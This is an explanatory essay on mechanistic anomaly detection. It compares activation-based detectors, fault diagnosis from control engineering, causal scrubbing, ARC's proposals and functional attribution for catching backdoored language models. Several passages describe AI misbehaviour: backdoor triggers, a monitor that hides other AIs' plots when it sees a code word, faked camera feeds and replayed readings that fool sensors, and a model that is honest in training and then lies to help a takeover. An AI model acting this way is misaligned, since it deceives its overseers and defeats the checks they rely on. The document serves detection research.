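The direct way to measure a component's effect on the answer is to replace its output with another value, run the rest of the network, and see how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements at once from the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each component's output.

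Let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Let o be the output of one attention head (a part of an attention block) on the current prompt, and let ō be that head's average output. The estimated effect of replacing o with ō is

ΔS ≈ (ō − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o

Suppose o is (2, 1), ō is (0.5, 1) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The estimated change in S is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2. If S was 0.7, replacing the head's output with ō should lower S to −0.5 and change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

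The detector repeats this for every head in a layer to get a list of effects. It then compares the list with the lists from trusted prompts, using Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor as before. A unit with no influence on the answer has a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the list, however unusual its activation is.

The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. If a later unit responds only to values above 5 and currently receives 4, its gradient is zero, even though replacing the 4 with an 8 would activate it.

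EleutherAI tried several versions. Some replaced only part of a head's output, along the directions in which it varied most. Others, called "probe shift", measured how the same replacements affected a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.

| Features, scored by local outlier factor | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
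| Probe shift | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Attribution has a small advantage on Mistral because its averages include squaring, for which Johnston and colleagues give no activation result. On the nine sets that both methods cover, attribution averages 0.837 and activations average 0.846. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise says that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

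Attribution features did much better than activations in a few cases. On Mistral's inference questions, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with effects on the answer and 0.513 with activations. On Llama's sentiment questions, probe shift scored 0.741 and activations scored 0.488. Simply joining the two kinds of feature, or averaging their scores, did not improve the overall results.

The attribution detectors may also have examined the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts to find the connections that switch the model from one rule to the other. One connection, between the MLP blocks in two of the last layers, seemed to matter for several question sets. The detectors patched attention heads, so they could not have found this connection. The swapping experiment can't serve as a detector because it requires known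 Bob prompts.

Two methods that did not search for unusual activations performed worse. One was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, which averaged 0.642 on Mistral. It was modelled on Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, which were much more successful. The other method measured how far the model's answers shifted when the prompt repeated the question and suggested "no", and it scored 0.506.

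### Do the activation detectors agree?

Johnston and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. The researchers suggest that most activation detectors make the same distinctions.

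These correlations compare AUROCs, with one point for each question set and layer, not the scores of individual prompts. AUROC ranged from below 0.5 on science questions to 1.0 on arithmetic, so any two detectors that do much better on arithmetic than on science will correlate strongly. Two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.8 could still miss different prompts. A designer needs the correlation between scores within a question set to know whether a second detector would catch what the first one misses.

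### Mechanism or persona?

A detector could get a perfect AUROC on this test without detecting Bob's rule. The model has to use the name to determine which character is answering, and the detector could be responding to that step alone.

Johnston and colleagues report results separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and questions on which they differ. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on Mistral when they agree and 0.790 when they differ, and 0.750 and 0.712 on Llama. The detectors were therefore not simply recognising wrong answers. But we can't tell from these results whether they detected Bob's rule or his persona, because a detector of either would do about equally well on both groups.

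The modular addition dataset gives better evidence of what the detector responds to. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule on that dataset, yet the local outlier factor separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.999, so it is very unlikely that the detector was responding to the rule. It probably responded to the model's internal distinction between Alice-like and Bob-like names, though the model might also have begun to process Bob's questions differently without changing its answers much.

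There is also some evidence that the two mechanisms overlap. In the 2023 experiments, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer when the model was answering as Bob, especially in the middle layers. EleutherAI suggests that a quirky model may compute both answers and choose between them at the end. Much of the processing would then be the same for Alice and Bob, and the activations before the choice might differ mainly in persona.

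A third group of names could distinguish between the two explanations. The model would learn to treat these names as a distinct character who answers correctly, and the designer would leave them out of the trusted set. A detector that responds to personas would flag this character, but one that responds to faulty rules should not.

### Later work

Johnston and colleagues describe their experiments as exploratory. They used simple questions and triggers, and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. They think the methods may be useful where occasional misses are acceptable, and recommend testing them on tasks much closer to the intended use. EleutherAI had already given MAD a lower priority after the Llama results.

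Keenan and colleagues returned to the quirky arithmetic models in 2026 and report that functional attribution separates both the characters' processes and the words they produce. Activation detectors already scored almost perfectly on arithmetic, so Llama's population and sentiment questions would be a harder test.

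## How do control engineers tell a sensor fault from a process fault?

Most of EleutherAI's detectors compare a new activation with earlier ones. Since the 1970s, control engineers have developed another way to find faults in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. They build a model of the machine, use it to predict each sensor reading, and test the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction.

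The two main explanations for an abnormal reading are a sensor fault, where the machine is fine but the reading is wrong, and a process fault, such as a leak, where the machine has changed and the reading is correct.

*Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) traces the model-based approach to Beard, who proposed in 1971 that a model could replace duplicate sensors. In practice, according to Chen, engineers most often just check whether a signal has passed a fixed limit, which is a simple form of anomaly detection. This check raises false alarms when the machine moves to a new operating point, and one fault can push many signals past their limits, which makes the cause hard to find.

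Suppose a heater keeps a water tank 20 degrees above room temperature, and an alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 30 degrees. If the operator doubles the power, the difference settles at 40 and sets off the alarm, although everything is working. If the tank then starts losing so much heat that the difference drops back to 20, the alarm stops despite the fault. Engineers can avoid both errors by using a model that predicts a difference of 40 from the heater's power, since the measurement matches that prediction in the first case but falls 20 degrees short in the second.

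### An observer for a water tank

Engineers usually describe the plant (the machine or process under control) with two equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + R₁f(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + R₂f(k)

Here x(k) is the plant's true state at step k, u(k) the control settings, y(k) the sensor readings and f(k) the faults. The matrices A, B and C describe the healthy plant. A sensor fault appears only in the second equation, while a process fault appears in the first and so changes the state and everything that depends on it.

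An observer is a simulation of the healthy plant that uses the real readings to correct its estimate x̂ of the state:

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lr(k)

Without the correction, an error in the starting estimate might never fade. As *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018) explains, the designer chooses L to make A − LC stable, and the residual r then vanishes if there is no fault. Writing e for the error x − x̂ gives

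e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k) + (R₁ − LR₂)f(k)

r(k) = Ce(k) + R₂f(k)

The control settings and the state have cancelled out, so once the starting error has faded, the residual depends only on the faults, however hot or cold the tank is.

For the tank, let x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), where x is the number of degrees above room temperature, and let u = 2 and L = 0.5. The table shows the residual after each of two faults.

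| Steps after the fault | Sensor reads 5 degrees too high | Tank loses an extra degree per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Eventually | 0.8 | −1.7 |

If the sensor fails suddenly, the fault causes a jump that partly fades, while the heat loss causes a gradual change. But a sensor can also drift. The extra heat loss would gradually cool the tank from 20 degrees to 10, and a sensor that drifted down along the same curve would give identical readings. With only one sensor, no test of the readings can tell these two faults apart.

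The fading can also hide a fault. If the tank lost no heat, the first residual would fall from 5 to zero while the sensor still read 5 degrees too high. Chen saw this in a laboratory pendulum, where the residual for a fault in one of the sensors soon returned to zero although the fault remained. No choice of L in a standard observer fixed the problem. According to *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), every observer-based residual for a linear plant is a filtered version of the same basic signal, so redesigning the observer changes which faults stand out but adds no new information.

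### Three thermometers

If several sensors measure the same thing, engineers can compare them directly. Suppose three thermometers in the tank read 20.1, 19.9 and 25.0. The differences are

- first minus second: 0.2
- first minus third: −4.9
- second minus third: −5.1.

Both large differences involve the third thermometer, so it is probably the faulty one. This is a parity check. In general, the readings are y = Cx + f, and the designer picks a matrix V for which VC = 0. The residual is then

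r = Vy = Vf

and the true temperature has no effect on it. Each column of V shows the pattern that one faulty sensor produces. For the third thermometer the column is (0, −1, −1), and the observed differences are close to five times that.

Suppose the true temperature is 20 and somebody adds 5 degrees to the first two readings, which become 25.1 and 24.9, while the third stays at 20.0. The differences are 0.2, 5.1 and 4.9, so the third thermometer again looks faulty, although it is the only one that is right. Adding 5 to the first two readings changes the differences in the same way as subtracting 5 from the third. If somebody raises all three readings by the same amount, the differences stay normal.

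Majority voting of this kind is common in fly-by-wire aircraft and nuclear reactors, according to Chen. It works when sensors fail separately, but an attacker can make them fail together. The Alignment Research Center's two-sensor proposal is meant for that case and tests why the readings agree instead of whether they do.

Duplicate sensors also cost money and take up space. With a model, a designer can check one thermometer against its own earlier reading and the heater:

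r(k) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k)

*Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) argues that all failure detection relies on redundancy, meaning known relations among the measured quantities. The reliability of detection therefore depends on how well those relations hold when the model is imperfect.

### Giving each fault its own pattern

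A single residual can show that something is wrong, but identifying the fault usually takes several. Engineers design "structured residuals" so that each one responds to some faults and not others. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes a version in which each residual is unaffected by one fault. When that fault occurs, all the other residuals exceed their thresholds.

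Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives an example from the motor that moves a cabin-pressure valve in a passenger aircraft. The first of its four residuals compares the measured voltage U with the voltage expected from the current I and the speed ω:

r₁ = U − RI − k_E ω

where R is the motor's electrical resistance and k_E is a constant. The second residual compares the motor's torque with its load and doesn't use the voltage. The third combines both equations in a way that eliminates the current, and the fourth compares the positions of the motor and the valve flap. These equations imply the following patterns.

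| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensor | changes | changes | | |
| Flap position sensor | | changes | changes | changes |
| Voltage sensor | changes | | changes | |
| Higher motor resistance | changes | | changes | |

The last two rows are the same, although one is for a sensor fault and the other for a process fault. Engineers can tell them apart by changing the current. At 2 amps, a 0.1-ohm rise in resistance makes r₁ 0.2 volts, and so does a voltage sensor that reads 0.2 volts too high. At 4 amps, the resistance fault makes r₁ 0.4 volts, while the sensor fault still makes it 0.2 volts.

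Isermann therefore combines the residuals with running estimates of the motor's physical parameters. Even then, these two faults differ in only one symptom. If the voltage stays roughly constant, he suggests briefly applying a test signal to the motor to get more information. The finished system could diagnose ten faults.

Sensor faults are easier to isolate than faults in actuators, the parts that carry out control commands. Chen shows that a designer can always make a residual that is unaffected by faults in a given sensor, basically by leaving out that sensor's reading. To make one that is unaffected by faults in a given actuator, the designer needs a combination of readings that the actuator doesn't affect, and there may not be one.

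### Ignoring harmless disturbances

A healthy plant also departs from its model when something harmless disturbs it. An unknown-input observer ignores such disturbances, even if nobody knows their size or timing. The designer adds a term to the state equation,

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ed(k) + R₁f(k)

where d(k) is the unknown disturbance and E says how it affects the state. The observer's residual then depends only on combinations of readings that Ed(k) can't change.

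Suppose a model predicts the temperatures of two rooms, and a detector adds up the prediction errors. Someone opens a door between the rooms, and heat moves from the first to the second, leaving the first 3 degrees colder than predicted and the second 3 degrees warmer. The errors of −3 and +3 sum to zero, as they would however much heat moved. If the first room has a broken window instead, the errors are −3 and 0, and their sum of −3 reveals the fault. But the detector would miss a faulty fan that blew heat from the first room to the second, because the errors would again be −3 and +3.

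This is an attractive model for tolerating benign novelty in MAD. The observer can accept large disturbances without examples of them, whereas a detector fitted to a trusted set may flag any harmless event outside that set. However, the designer has to know E, which for a MAD detector means knowing how harmless novelty changes the activations. In Mistral, a designer could make the detector ignore the direction that separated easy population questions from hard ones, but nobody knows the corresponding direction for a defence of the vault that no one has thought of yet.

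Control engineers have a milder version of this problem. They usually know how an external disturbance enters the plant, but not how errors in their own model do. Chen treats those errors as a disturbance and estimates E, which worked in simulations of a jet engine and other plants. He also notes that making a detector less sensitive to modelling errors can make it less sensitive to faults. Such methods are hard to apply even to physical machines. Zolghadri (2013) judged that the use of advanced model-based methods in real aerospace systems had "remained extremely limited".

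### Replayed readings and secret signals

An attacker who doesn't know how a residual test works can still defeat it by recording sensor readings during normal operation and replaying them later. As long as the heater stays at its usual setting, the old readings fit the tank's equation as well as live ones would, so the residual stays small whatever is happening in the tank.

The operator can expose the replay by adding a small secret signal w(k) to the control setting. Suppose w is +0.5 or −0.5 at random in each step. The live temperature responds to it, so the residual

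r(k) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − 2 − w(k)

contains only noise. A recording contains the response to an older signal w′, so the residual is w′(k) − w(k) plus noise. The operator multiplies each residual by w(k) and averages the results. The average should be about 0 for live readings and −0.25 for a replay. If the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 live steps has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a replay stands out clearly.

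The secret signal makes the tank's temperature vary by about a degree, so the operator can't control it as precisely. The protection also fails against an attacker who can read the control signal and simulate the tank's response.

A vault could have a light that flickers at secret times. An old video would show the wrong flickers, but live video of a fake diamond would show the right ones. The method tests whether the reading responds to current conditions, but the owner also wants to know whether the diamond is real.

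### Causes, effects and recorded values

Hendrik Suhr, David Kaltenpoth and Jilles Vreeken formalise the difference between sensor and process faults in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, where "mechanistic" refers to the outside world.

In this model, each variable has a true value X* and a recorded value X, which are normally equal. The true value depends on the variable's causes and random noise. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value with a random one, so other variables don't change. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, which can also change the variables that depend on it.

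Suppose a heater warms a tank, which warms a pipe. At the heater's current setting, the tank should be at 20 degrees and the pipe at 18.

| Recorded tank | Recorded pipe | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | The tank's sensor is wrong, because the pipe has not warmed up. |
| 30 | 28 | The tank really is hotter than it should be. |
| 20 | 28 | Either the pipe is hotter or its sensor is wrong. |

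"Simplest" means needing the fewest separate failures. In their simulations, each kind of anomaly affects a given variable in about 0.35% of samples. If failures are independent, an explanation that needs a second one is nearly 300 times less likely before seeing the readings. Preferring fewer failures gives the method the same weakness as voting among thermometers. An attacker who fakes the tank and pipe readings together can produce the second row, which the method would attribute to a single change in the tank.

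The third row is ambiguous because the pipe doesn't affect any other variable in the model. If both kinds of anomaly draw their replacement values from the same distribution, no amount of data can separate them there. For the other variables, Suhr and colleagues prove that the data determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs at each variable, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The proof assumes that the causal graph (which variables affect which), the normal behaviour and the replacement distributions are known, that causes act through polynomial functions, and that the noise is Gaussian. An individual sample may still be misclassified, because the same readings may be possible under both explanations.

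### How well does the causal method work?

The CALI algorithm predicts each variable from its causes and searches for a small set of anomalies that explains the prediction errors. It doesn't need clean reference data, because a few outliers hardly affect the fitted predictions.

The researchers tested CALI on measurements from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus built for testing causal methods. Given the correct causal graph and anomalies of medium strength, CALI identified 87% of the root causes according to one table and 90% according to the main text. Removing 20 links from the graph lowered this share by 15 percentage points, while adding 20 false links did not lower it.

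Results were much weaker on measurements of proteins in immune cells, where the anomalies were subtler. With the accepted graph, CALI identified only 19% of the root causes. It classified the type correctly for 86% of those it detected, compared with 66% for a simpler method that checks whether any downstream variable looks unusual. When CALI had to learn the graph from the data, neither method was consistently better at telling the types apart on the real datasets.

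They also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed a 9.4-mile trip that took 12 seconds and cost $2.50, and CALI correctly classified the distance as a measurement error. Its mechanistic anomalies included a $220 fare for a trip of under a minute, which may have been fraud, and a $52 fare for 1.8 miles, the fixed price for trips to or from JFK airport. The airport fare is a case of benign novelty. CALI detected that an unusual process had set the price, but that doesn't show whether anything was wrong.

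The definitions also assume that recorded values have no effects of their own, which is false in many control systems. If a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the thermostat turns down the heating and the room gets colder. The fault begins in the sensor but spreads like a process fault. Suhr and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### A backdoored network still follows its weights

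A leak changes the equation a tank follows, so the tank's behaviour would differ from the predictions of even a perfect model of the healthy tank. A backdoored network always computes what its weights specify, so a perfect model of the network would leave no such difference, or residual. A residual appears only relative to a simpler model fitted to trusted behaviour, such as a linear prediction of one layer from another.

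If the tank's designer uses 0.89 instead of 0.9 in the equation, the one-step prediction at 20 degrees is off by 0.2, which can hide small leaks. Correcting the number removes false residuals and makes real faults easier to see. But a MAD designer who keeps improving the predictor will eventually also remove the residuals that reveal the backdoor, and has no labelled anomalies for judging when to stop.

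Engineers can also draw on physical laws. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) explains that fault diagnosis often uses physical models rather than models fitted to data, because the predictions must hold over a wide range when faults are large. A MAD designer has no independent theory of how the network should process an unfamiliar input, and usually has no list of possible faults to use in designing structured residuals.

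The vault itself is a physical system with real sensors, but to detect tampering from residuals, the owner would need a separate model of what the cameras should show if nobody tampers with them. The AI's own model predicts what the cameras will show under each plan, including plans that tamper with them. If it predicts the faked images correctly, its prediction will match the camera's output and the residual will be zero.

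## Can a detector test how an output was computed?

If a network computed an output in its usual way, the components it normally relies on should be enough to reproduce that output. A detector can test this by disabling all other components and comparing the new output with the original.

### Partial circuits

Erik Jenner suggests a detector based on a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them. The designer searches for a circuit that accounts for the model's outputs on the trusted set, and the detector flags any new input whose output the circuit doesn't account for. The designer doesn't have to work out what the components represent, which is the hardest part of ordinary interpretability research.

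In one of Jenner's examples, an AI monitor reports bad behaviour by other AI systems unless it detects a secret code word. On trusted data, whether it raises an alarm depends only on whether it detects bad behaviour. During a real plot, it stays silent partly because of the code word. A circuit that leaves out the code word would predict an alarm, so the monitor's silence would expose it.

One way to test a circuit is causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some activations could change without affecting the network's behaviour. The test replaces those activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

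The earlier network that computes f = 3a + 2b + 10t shows how this could detect anomalies. On the trusted set, a and b are each 1 or −1 and t is always 0, so a circuit containing only a and b is enough to compute f. Scrubbing replaces t with its value on a random trusted input, which is 0.

| Input | Network's output | Output after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted: a = 1, b = 1, t = 0 | 5 | 5 |
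| Strange input, usual mechanism: a = 10, b = 1, t = 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Unusual mechanism: a = −1, b = −1, t = 1 | 5 | −5 |

The detector passes the strange input and flags the last one, although the last one produces the same output as the trusted input. Attribution patching would use a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing t. Scrubbing replaces t and runs the network again, which takes more computation but gives an exact result.

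The match after scrubbing is rarely perfect in a real network, so researchers often measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the loss is 2.0 for the full model, 5.0 when everything is scrambled and 2.3 after scrubbing, the circuit recovers 90% of the difference. A detector could flag inputs on which scrubbing raises the loss much more than on trusted inputs.

### Which circuit?

Many circuits can fit the same trusted data. The whole network is one of them, but it also accounts for every anomaly, so a detector that used it as the circuit would never flag anything. Even in the small example, a circuit that includes t fits the trusted set as well as one that doesn't.

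The designer therefore has to prefer small circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* lists minimality as one of three criteria for a circuit, along with preserving the model's behaviour and confining it to a small part of the network. A circuit can also be too small. If a component matters for only one trusted input in a thousand, leaving it out hardly changes the average loss, but the detector will flag every input that depends on it.

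Searching for the right circuit is also difficult. A network with 1,000 components has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets of components, too many to check. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the test to a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, but it was testing interpretations of those models rather than looking for anomalies.

### ARC's rule for uncertain explanations

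The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a cautious rule that flags an input if any set of causes covering at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour fails to explain that input, so the detector doesn't have to choose a single explanation.

If the causes are separate, a set that leaves out a cause can qualify only if that cause's share is at most ε. The rule therefore flags an input that relies on a single cause exactly when that cause is this rare. The false alarm rate on ordinary inputs is the combined share of all legitimate causes that are this rare. For example, if ε is 0.1%, 40 legitimate causes with a share of 0.05% each would produce false alarms on 2% of inputs.

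In ARC's example with a billion equally common causes and an ε of one in a billion, the rule would therefore flag every ordinary input. ARC suggests two remedies:

- **A smaller ε.** At half of one billionth, no cause can be left out and the false alarms disappear. But the designer then has to be confident that tampering explains less than one in two billion trusted cases.
- **More typical plans.** The AI system could choose its plans so that they succeed for roughly the same mix of reasons as in the trusted data. Tampering would then be about as rare as it was there.

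The rule must also restrict what counts as a set of causes. If "every case except this one" were allowed, that set would cover nearly all of the trusted behaviour and explain nothing about the new input, so the rule would flag every new input. Christiano and Xu want forming a set to be more like choosing terms from a sum than sorting individual cases into good and bad.

### What has ARC published since?

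Nobody can run this rule on a real network yet, because it requires a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to find explanations in trained models. ARC's recent progress is on a more basic problem, predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, summarises the work. The central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs. A mechanistic method does not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

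If a unit returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 0.399. One can calculate this directly from those definitions, while averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. According to ARC, its algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) also beats sampling. The algorithm calculates the means, variances and more complicated statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before.

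ARC has since developed methods for other random problems and launched a public contest to improve the algorithm. But these results are averages over untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training and use it to improve the estimates. ARC acknowledges in the summary that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type.

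MAD has become an optional part of ARC's plan. ARC now mainly hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model to lower that estimate. The summary's author writes that nobody has turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The riskier of ARC's two main assumptions is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, and the post gives this less than even odds. If the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

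### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues compare how small weight changes affect the model's losses on the new input and on trusted inputs, so they don't need to find an explanation. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together.

The method works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights w* and take many small random steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards weights that work well on trusted data, and a pull back towards w*.
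2. After each step, record the loss on the new input and on a separate set of trusted inputs. The loss on the new input measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's output, so the designer doesn't need to know the right answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

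In symbols, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted z of corr_w [ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

where ℓ is the loss, ŷ is the original model's output for x, and the correlation is taken over the random weights w. For image classifiers, an alternative is to average within each class and take the highest result, because a real airplane only has to resemble other airplanes.

Suppose a classifier has one weight for wings and another for a checkerboard, and each step changes them by independent amounts du and dv with equal variance. The loss on a trusted airplane changes by −3du and the loss on a new airplane by −2du, so the two changes have a correlation of 1. The loss on a frog with a checkerboard changes by −du − 2dv, and the correlation between this change and the trusted airplane's is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

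This score also handles the adding network correctly. If the loss is the squared error, multiplying an input by ten multiplies its loss by 100 for every choice of weights. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the score doesn't change.

### Why should a backdoor respond differently?

The researchers' explanation depends on how sensitive the trusted loss is to changes in different directions of weight space. A direction is "sharp" if a small change quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs and "flat" if it has little effect. For small changes, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

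Cov[ ℓ(z), ℓ(z′) ] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian of the trusted loss, which describes its curvature. The designer sets β, which controls how strongly the random steps favour weights that perform well on trusted data, and γ, which controls how strongly they favour weights close to w*.

The argument then has three steps:

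1. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, or standard tests would reveal it. It should therefore depend mostly on flat directions.
2. Ordinary inputs depend mostly on sharp directions.
3. Σ doesn't mix the two kinds of direction, so if the separation is complete, the covariance between a triggered input and a trusted one is zero.

Several of the assumptions hold only roughly. The formula requires H to have no completely flat directions, but in real neural networks it has some, so Keenan and colleagues offer the argument as geometric intuition. The separation is also incomplete in practice, so they derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. Here R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with the gradients of normal inputs than with those of anomalies, and A measures how much more strongly the random steps affect anomalies than normal inputs. The derivation assumes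 that no two gradients point in opposite directions along any of H's axes.

The researchers checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H exactly. For normal inputs, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. R²A was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. They note that larger models may behave differently.

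The first step is reasonable for a backdoor that somebody added without harming normal performance. But a harmless mechanism that the model never uses on the trusted set, such as a new way of defending the vault, would also depend on directions along which the trusted loss is flat, so the detector could flag it too.

### Results on image backdoors

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers. To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, the researchers used a "defense effectiveness rating":

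DER = ½ (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1)

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.95.

The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. The best of seven earlier defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with others and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. These scores mean that, on average, attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy did with functional attribution, and by about 67 points more with STRIP.

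These ratings are best cases because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which images are triggered. STRIP had the same advantage, so its comparison with the method is fair, but five of the other defences used default settings. The 0.93 is also for the best of three versions of the method. The other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91, and on one attack against Tiny ImageNet they scored 0.50, no better than using no defence.

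The advantage was smaller when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%. The best online version averaged 0.63 in that test, compared with 0.59 for the strongest earlier defence. An offline version, which also compares the new images with one another, reached 0.70 with 0.1% altered and 0.97 in the main test.

### Results on language models

The table shows AUROCs for three backdoored language models. VAE is a variational autoencoder fitted to the activations.

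| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A software engineer's biography, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The activation detectors nearly match functional attribution on Gemma's fixed tag, but the gap is large for the biography trigger. The gap on the tag was also large early in training, before Gemma had fully learned to respond to it. At that stage, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 and functional attribution had 0.999. Functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000 on one model trained to keep its activations looking normal.

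Each language-model test used about 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts, which is enough to show a large difference between detectors but too few to measure a false alarm rate much below 0.3%. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, as in the earlier example, a useful detector might need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

### Tests beyond backdoors

The method also separated Bob's addition questions from Alice's in the quirky models, with an AUROC of 1.000. But this test was easier than EleutherAI's later ones. The new questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the detector could compare the test questions with one another, and it could have scored perfectly just by recognising the character's name.

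The method was competitive on unfamiliar images but not the best overall. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the online version had AUROCs of 0.797 on images similar to the familiar ones and 0.811 on very different ones. A nearest-neighbour detector had AUROCs of 0.802 and 0.824. The offline version did better on the very different images, at 0.862. These tests used a modified score that compares the model's whole output distribution before and after each change to the weights. The offline version also detected four kinds of adversarial example, with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982.

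Adding images with a trigger to the trusted set of a CIFAR-10 classifier did surprisingly little harm, as the table shows.

| Contamination | Average over all trusted images | Best class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Averaging limits the damage because a triggered image correlates strongly with only a small part of the trusted set. Contamination may affect the class average more because the classifier labels every triggered image "airplane". If the contaminating images all count as airplanes, they make up about a third of that class.

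### Cost

Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2B and about 26 seconds on Llama 8B. Checking a million prompts on Gemma 2B would take one GPU about 139 days.

These times are averages for batches of 939 prompts that share the same random steps. To check one prompt as it arrives, the designer would have to repeat the steps or store the altered weights (1,000 sets in these tests). On image classifiers, about 250 steps worked almost as well as 2,000 and cut the time from 120 to 15 milliseconds per image. Fifty trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoor.

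### How much detail does a reason need?

A MAD detector has to treat a model's betrayal of its operators as a new mechanism, even if the model planned it all along. Christiano and Xu describe a video-prediction model whose goal is to produce paperclips. During training, it makes honest predictions because its survival depends on them. After deployment, it gives false answers to help start a robot rebellion.

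They accept that both behaviours involve the same parts of the model, so a detector that checks only which parts are in use would miss the change. But they hope that in training the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and that after the betrayal the answers vary because of its strategy.

Suppose b is 1 or −1 depending on what the model believes, d is 1 if it decides to be honest and −1 if it decides to lie, and its answer is d × b. On the trusted set, d is always 1. Two descriptions then fit every trusted answer:

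- The answer is what the model believes.
- The answer is whatever best serves the model's goal.

If the model believes 1 but answers −1, the first description fails but the second still holds. More trusted data of the same kind can't show which description the detector should use.

Filan raised this problem with Xu, using the example of a model that waits until a takeover is possible. Jenner argues that "it serves the model's goal" is an incomplete explanation of the model's answer. A sufficient explanation would also have to cover why the model thinks this particular answer serves its goal, which should involve its belief about whether it can take over. Throughout training the model believed it couldn't, so a belief that it could would be new.

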